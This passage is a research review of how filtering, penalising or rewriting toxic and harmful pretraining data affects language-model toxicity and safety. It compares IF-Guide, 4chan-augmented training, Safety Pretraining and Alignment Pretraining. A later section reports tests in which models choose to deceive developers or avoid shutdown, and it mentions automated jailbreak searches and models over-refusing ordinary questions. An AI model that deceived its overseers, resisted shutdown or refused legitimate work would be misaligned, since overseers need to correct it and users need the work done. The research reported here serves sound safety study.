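Human judges agreed that all the methods reduced toxicity. But once a model produced little toxic text, most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. One described a Belgian-style beer, and another advertised double bass and bassoon lessons.

Many of the suspect scores were for text that mentioned an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training-data filter. As real insults became rarer, harmless mentions that the classifier misjudged could make up a larger share of what it flagged, even if the filtered model wrote about gay people no more often.

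The difference between 87% and 31% in the comparison above is too large to dismiss as measurement error, but the difference between 2% and 1% may be due entirely to false alarms. A developer who kept adjusting filters to push the score closer to zero might mainly teach the model to avoid certain groups and topics.

### Penalising toxic text instead of deleting it

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, compared training-data filters with newer methods. They trained four models with between 160 million and about one billion parameters on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages linked from Reddit. For each model, they tried:

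- a word filter, which removed training examples containing a word from the Shutterstock list;
- a toxicity filter, which removed examples that a classifier called Detoxify scored above 0.25;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a finished model on pairs of texts to favour the less toxic one;
- reward-augmented decoding (RAD), in which a second model scores the likeliest next tokens as the text is written and makes the less toxic ones more probable;
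- their own method, IF-Guide.

Clean text replaced whatever the data filter removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text. Any difference between the models therefore can't be due to a smaller corpus.

IF-Guide tries to find the parts of the training data that make a model toxic, whether or not they look toxic to a classifier. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted for slightly more:

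1. The researchers collect prompts with toxic continuations and prompts with harmless ones.
2. They estimate how much each token in the training data makes the toxic continuations more likely, and subtract its effect on the harmless ones. This helps to exclude common words that make any text more likely.
3. They rank the documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high the scores are.
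4. Working down the ranking, they select high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data.
5. They train a new model to predict the other tokens as usual and to give the selected ones a low probability.

If T is the set of selected tokens in a text, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Training lowers this total. The first sum falls when the model predicts ordinary tokens well, and the second falls when it gives the selected tokens less probability. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0, the model still reads the selected tokens as context but does not learn to produce them.

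The table gives the results for the billion-parameter Pythia model. As in DeepMind's test, each toxicity figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. A second classifier measured implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts harmless text, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxic, all prompts | Toxic, toxic prompts | Implicitly toxic, all prompts | Perplexity |
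|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 84.8% | 56.3% | 18.74 |
| Word filter | 44.8% | 63.7% | 45.5% | 18.48 |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 51.3% | 41.0% | 18.58 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 69.2% | 40.6% | 19.14 |
| RAD | 13.8% | 25.4% | 27.8% | – |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 10.1% | 23.0% | 22.22 |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 2.0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | – |

For all four models, the toxicity filter did better than the word filter and, across all prompts, better than preference training. But it left far more toxicity than RAD, even though the same classifier filtered the data and scored the results. This may be partly because the filter scored long training examples as a whole, so it could miss a single toxic sentence in an otherwise harmless page, while the test scored continuations of at most 20 tokens. Reddit replies are short, so a dialogue filter should have less trouble with this.

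RAD is the method in the table most like an output filter, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a second model during generation. Unlike BlenderBot's filter, it adjusts each token as the model writes and never blocks a finished reply. Its advantage over the training-data filters is therefore consistent with DeepMind's results but does not directly replicate them.

Every method except DPO was less effective against implicit toxicity than against open toxicity. The toxicity filter reduced openly toxic results by 40% and implicitly toxic ones by 27%, while IF-Guide reduced them by 89% and 59%. Implicit toxicity, such as a politely worded stereotype, remains difficult to remove whether the developer works on the data or the output.

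### Why the penalty mattered

IF-Guide's advantage comes from both choosing better tokens and penalising them. With λ at 0, which ignores the chosen tokens without penalising them, the 410-million-parameter model produced at least one toxic continuation for 26% of prompts, compared with 33% for the toxicity filter. Coalson and colleagues ignored only 2% of the tokens, so influence scores seem to find harmful text more precisely than the classifier does. Setting λ to 1, which adds the penalty, cut the figure to 9%.

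Using influence scores only to choose whole documents for deletion worked poorly, because whole documents contain too much harmless text. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced the smallest model's toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by about a third and raised perplexity by 21%.

The penalty raised perplexity on harmless text from 18.74 to 22.22 in the Pythia model with a billion parameters and from 17.83 to 23.01 in a Llama model of similar size, while both training-data filters slightly lowered it. With λ above 1, training became unstable and the models often repeated tokens endlessly. BlenderBot 3's developers had a similar problem when they trained on negative examples alone. Applying IF-Guide to models that had finished pretraining raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still cut toxicity by a factor of at least three, measured as the average score of the worst of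 25 continuations.

Influence scores also take a lot of computation. Scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model would take 145 hours on one high-end chip, though the team reduced this to 7.5 hours by using a much smaller model and shortcuts. They say the method is not yet practical for the largest commercial models.

The comparison may favour IF-Guide somewhat. Its developers ran the tests, and they took the toxic examples that guide it from the same benchmark they tested it on, though with different prompts. On two other benchmarks, RAD usually left less toxicity than IF-Guide. None of the tests involved a conversation, so they do not show whether IF-Guide would stop a chatbot from agreeing with an insult.

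### Filtering out knowledge and filtering out insults

Recent research on training-data filters often concerns dangerous knowledge rather than offensive language, and the case for filtering the data looks stronger there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. A blocklist flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

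Filtering the training data did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing knowledge. This was more than ten times as much training as models protected only after pretraining could withstand. An output filter cannot offer this protection for a model whose weights are public.

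But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. This weakness probably matters more for offensive language, because a model needs much less specialised knowledge to agree with a user's insult than to help with a weapon. DeepMind's results fit this explanation. Its strictest training-data filter cut the toxicity rate by three quarters when the model wrote without a prompt, but only by about half after toxic prompts.

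*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which also concerns dangerous capabilities, argues that pretraining filters are the safer option for now because developers still lack robust safeguards to add afterwards. It also found that a developer could teach a model the filtered material later with fairly little compute, without retraining from scratch. If this also worked for dialects and personas, a developer who had filtered too much could repair some of the damage, provided they had kept the removed text.

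## Whether toxic pretraining data makes later control easier

The DeepMind and IF-Guide comparisons mostly tested models straight after pretraining, but developers now seldom release a model in that state. They train it further to be polite or adjust it as it generates text, and some researchers think this works better if the model was pretrained on plenty of offensive text. A person who has never come across a slur may repeat it without knowing what it is. If models are similar, removing every insult from the training data could produce a model that is less offensive at first but harder to correct.

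### Early evidence for clean text

In 2020, the evidence seemed to favour clean data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) collected the 100,000 sentence openings that DeepMind later used to compare filters. It also tested several ways to make a small version of GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on non-toxic web pages. The table shows how often at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic, according to Perspective API.

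| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further trained on non-toxic pages | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further trained on toxic pages | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Further trained with toxicity labels, then set to "non-toxic" | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Prevented from writing listed words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

Further training on clean pages worked much better than labels or a blocklist. Only a method that adjusted GPT-2's internal activations as it wrote did better, producing at least one toxic text for 17% of non-toxic prompts and 49% of toxic ones. Each text took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, so the team drew only ten per prompt, which gave the method fewer chances to produce a toxic one.

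However, GPT-2 had been trained on a good deal of toxic web text before this experiment. The results show that polite text late in training helps such a model, but not how a model trained on no toxic text would behave or how easily a developer could correct it.

Longpre and colleagues came closer to that question in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models less toxic. But filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects, as Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Li and colleagues suspected that a model with a poor grasp of toxicity would also be hard to steer away from it.

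### Why a rare concept is hard to adjust

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept, or feature, such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. The further the activations lie in the toxic direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic.

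This makes it possible to steer a model without retraining it. Let a be the activations, v a direction of length 1 that points away from toxicity, and s the strength of the adjustment. In simplified form, steering replaces a with

$$a'=a+s\,v$$

each time the model writes a token. Now take some unrelated feature, such as medical vocabulary, with direction w. Its strength in the activations is w · a, and steering changes it by

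$$w\cdot a'-w\cdot a=s\,(w\cdot v)$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, w · v is 0 and the medical vocabulary doesn't change. If w · v is −0.8, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from medicine almost as strongly.

Some overlap is unavoidable because a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign:

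$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

They first studied it in a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features. With N features in M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more, which is 0.43 here. The training text came from three artificial sources that each supplied four of the features, and the team varied how much text one of them contributed. Features from the two other sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Those from the underrepresented source started out more entangled, then approached the same level as it contributed more text.

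Toxicity is an underrepresented feature in filtered web text. Li and colleagues therefore predicted that adding toxic text would give a model a more distinct representation of toxicity, and that steering against toxicity would then do less harm to the rest of the model's behavior.

### Adding 4chan to web text

To test this on real language, they trained models with about one billion parameters, using the OLMo design. Every model was trained on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, the web collection already filtered with a blocklist. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules and a lot of abuse, to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, and trained two models on each mixture.

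The researchers compared the model trained with no 4chan text and the one trained with 25% by training probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect toxic sentences from each model's activations. Each probe used the activations of one of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. The 4chan model's probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average. But more of its heads had very accurate probes, which matters because the researchers steered only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

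The 4chan text did not damage the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on clean data scored 31.2% and the one trained on 10% toxic data scored 32.1%, after equal amounts of training.

### What happened after steering and further training

The team then tried to make the models less toxic. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last two columns show loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

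| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
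| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. However, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, made little difference to the toxicity of either model.

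The steering results are less impressive than they look, because the same setting harmed the 4chan model more than the clean one. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so it gave each token, on average, about 54% of the probability it had given before, compared with about 76% for the clean model. If toxicity were simply less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage there. Perhaps the same setting steered that model more strongly.

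Comparing settings with a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better, scoring 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage almost disappears. The 4chan model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model 13.33 at 2.88. The team had trained its probes on ToxiGen sentences, so if the steering used the same probes, the steering may have suited ToxiGen better.

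The preference-training result is better evidence for the claim. The two models ended with nearly the same loss, and the 4chan model was less toxic by 11 points on one test and 17 on the other. About half of this benefit appeared with 5% 4chan text. The benefit began to shrink above 15%, and steering worked best at 10%.

Li and colleagues did not train a model on the same amount of polite forum text. 4chan posts are informal, argumentative and often about groups of people, unlike much of C4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on more conversation rather than from the insults. The 4chan models also had more training text overall, because the team added the posts to a fixed amount of C4.

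The approach is risky for a model with public weights, because anyone can run the model without the steering, just as they can leave out an output filter. They then have the more toxic of the two models. The team also searched automatically for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 77 times against the 4chan model and 92 times against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

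### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that deleting harmful text could backfire, but they studied harmful requests more than offensive language. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages that classifiers had scored for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5. They then taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and finally trained it on mathematics problems. Training unrelated to safety, like this last step, often weakens a model's refusals.

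In the table, each row from the third onward adds something to the data in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on harmful pages | 20.0% |

One original page was a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. A language model turned it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong. For the refusals, a model turned harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.

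Only the first two rows compare keeping harmful text with deleting it, and they differ by five points. The rate falls another 24 points across the remaining rows, without any of the original pages being restored. So a model may need to read about harmful things, but this experiment gives little reason to think it needs the original text. Good responses to harmful text seem to help more. The BlenderBot team did something similar when it replaced replies, but it didn't include explanations.

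Maini and colleagues also trained the model on the original harmful pages, with a special warning marker inserted at about 5% of the positions in the text. The model learned to predict the marker wherever text was becoming harmful. As the model wrote, a search procedure considered several possible continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. With this method added, only 8.4% of harmful requests succeeded.

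This works somewhat like an output filter, except that the dialogue model scores safety itself. To do this, it must have seen harmful text with the marker. Teaching the model about the marker only after pretraining worked much less well, with about 30% of requests succeeding.

Five of the same researchers later studied timing. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models on harmless pages at first and brought in the rewritten pages and refusals at different points:

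- from the start;
- after 20% of pretraining;
- after 60% of pretraining;
- never.

With ordinary sampling, the model that never trained on them was the least safe right after pretraining. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models at that stage, and starting after 20% worked best once the models had also trained on mathematics. The models that relied on the warning marker did best when they had trained on it from the beginning, presumably because they had more time to learn what it meant.

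These results agree with the earlier finding that harmless text alone is not enough. But the study shares its data and much of its team with the first one, so it is not independent confirmation. It also included no model trained on ordinary unfiltered pages, so it can't show whether leaving harmful text unchanged would have been better than removing it.

### Why knowledge is different

The results for dangerous knowledge seem to contradict this. When O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons, their models still lacked that knowledge after a great deal of further training. They suggest that this is because a fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a model can acquire a tendency to insult people or obey harmful requests from almost anywhere, since it requires no precise knowledge.

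They present this as speculation, but they did test the models from *Safety Pretraining*. Models trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than those trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models also produced the unwanted behaviour when a prompt contained examples of it.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge is also probably harder to undo than filtering out insults. Anyone can write a few insults into a prompt for free, but someone who wanted to restore the missing facts might struggle to find good material. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the team behind a benchmark on dangerous knowledge reported spending more than $200,000 on its data and questions.

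*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering made a model easier to control in one case. The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter deleted whole documents, while another hid only the medical tokens within them. For the largest model, hiding tokens had about the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for deleting documents.

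The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with hidden tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The paper's explanation is that the model only has to notice unfamiliar words, not understand medicine. After token filtering, medical terms are unlike anything it has learned to write, so it can refuse whenever they appear. The filtered models were in fact poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

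Offensive language gives a model no such clue, because most insults consist of ordinary words. A developer could perhaps make a slur unfamiliar by hiding it everywhere in the training data, but couldn't do the same with "stupid", "owner", or the "Exactly" that endorsed an insult in the dog thread. The success with medicine is therefore weak evidence about filtering Reddit conversations.

### When the model reads the bad examples

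In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly, from science fiction and AI safety research. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and removed most discussion of AI from the data for one of them. For others, they kept all the data and added artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the text.

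They tested the models on questions that described a situation and offered two choices. In the misaligned choice, an AI might deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned choice. The ranges in the last column cover four ways of instructing the finished model, such as telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
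|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% to 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% to 32.5% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% to 26.9% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67.2% | 42.3% to 46.8% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% to 14.1% |

Filtering lowered the misaligned share by 14 points before post-training, but by only 4 to 10 points afterward. Training on good examples helped far more than filtering did. Among models that were also trained on good examples throughout, those with filtered data were at most about three points better after post-training, and slightly worse with one set of instructions.

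A model that read the bad examples throughout pretraining was worse than the unfiltered model at first but better after post-training, a pattern like the one in the 4chan experiment. Tice and colleagues think the cause may be the same. However, the bad examples did lasting harm when the model read them only near the end of pretraining.

The explanation is uncertain. The model with bad examples throughout had already begun to improve during the last stage of pretraining, while its training data still included them, and the researchers could not say why. They also trained only one model on each mixture, and choosing between two written options is very different from holding a conversation.

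None of these studies tested whether timing matters in the same way for offensive language. If it does, it would affect how developers use Reddit data. BlenderBot was pretrained on Reddit conversations and then trained on polite ones. RECAP started from a model trained on filtered Reddit conversations and was then trained on unfiltered ones, with no safety training afterward, which resembles the order that worked badly for Tice and colleagues.

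### How much of this applies to Reddit chatbots

Only the 4chan experiment tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model's toxic language easier to reduce later. The others concern harmful requests, scientific knowledge or the conduct of AI systems, but they support the idea that showing a model how to respond to bad material can work better than withholding the material. Some Reddit filters delete objections along with hostile comments. Those objections are the closest thing Reddit has to the refusals that Maini and colleagues had to create artificially.

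The 4chan result depends on what a developer does after pretraining. BlenderBot was mainly fine-tuned on polite conversations. This most resembles supervised fine-tuning, the treatment that benefited least from the toxic data. DialoGPT's developers released it with no comparable safety training. More toxic pretraining data would probably just have made chatbots like these more toxic. The argument for keeping offensive text is stronger for a developer who plans to use preference training.

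Even then, a developer who filters Reddit may not need to add toxic text back, because filters miss so much. Suppose 16.5% of replies are offensive, as the BlenderBot team's classifier found for human replies. A filter with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would leave a corpus in which 3.9% of replies were offensive. That is not far below the 5% of 4chan text that gave Li and colleagues about half the benefit of preference training. Under the much stricter definition, only 0.8% of Reddit comments are toxic, so even the unfiltered corpus would contain less toxic text than any of their 4chan mixtures. The comparison is loose because many 4chan posts are harmless and the insults that a filter misses tend to be subtle.

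The tests also leave out the most typical offence of these chatbots, which is agreeing with offensive remarks. Perspective API rated what the models wrote, and it would give a low toxicity score to "Exactly" or "I know right?" in reply to an insult. People on 4chan presumably endorse each other's insults too, so a model trained on their posts could learn to agree with offensive remarks as well as to recognise them. Steering the model away from toxic words might not stop it from agreeing.

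The developer of a model that imitates particular people may want to turn hostility up for a simulated argument and down for a public website. A distinct representation of toxicity might allow both, by adding or subtracting the same direction. Xu and colleagues did something similar by attaching style labels to Reddit replies, and their model needed hostile examples to learn from. Li and colleagues mention role-playing as a case where excluding data could have unintended consequences, but they steered their models only away from toxicity and did not test how well the models could play a character.
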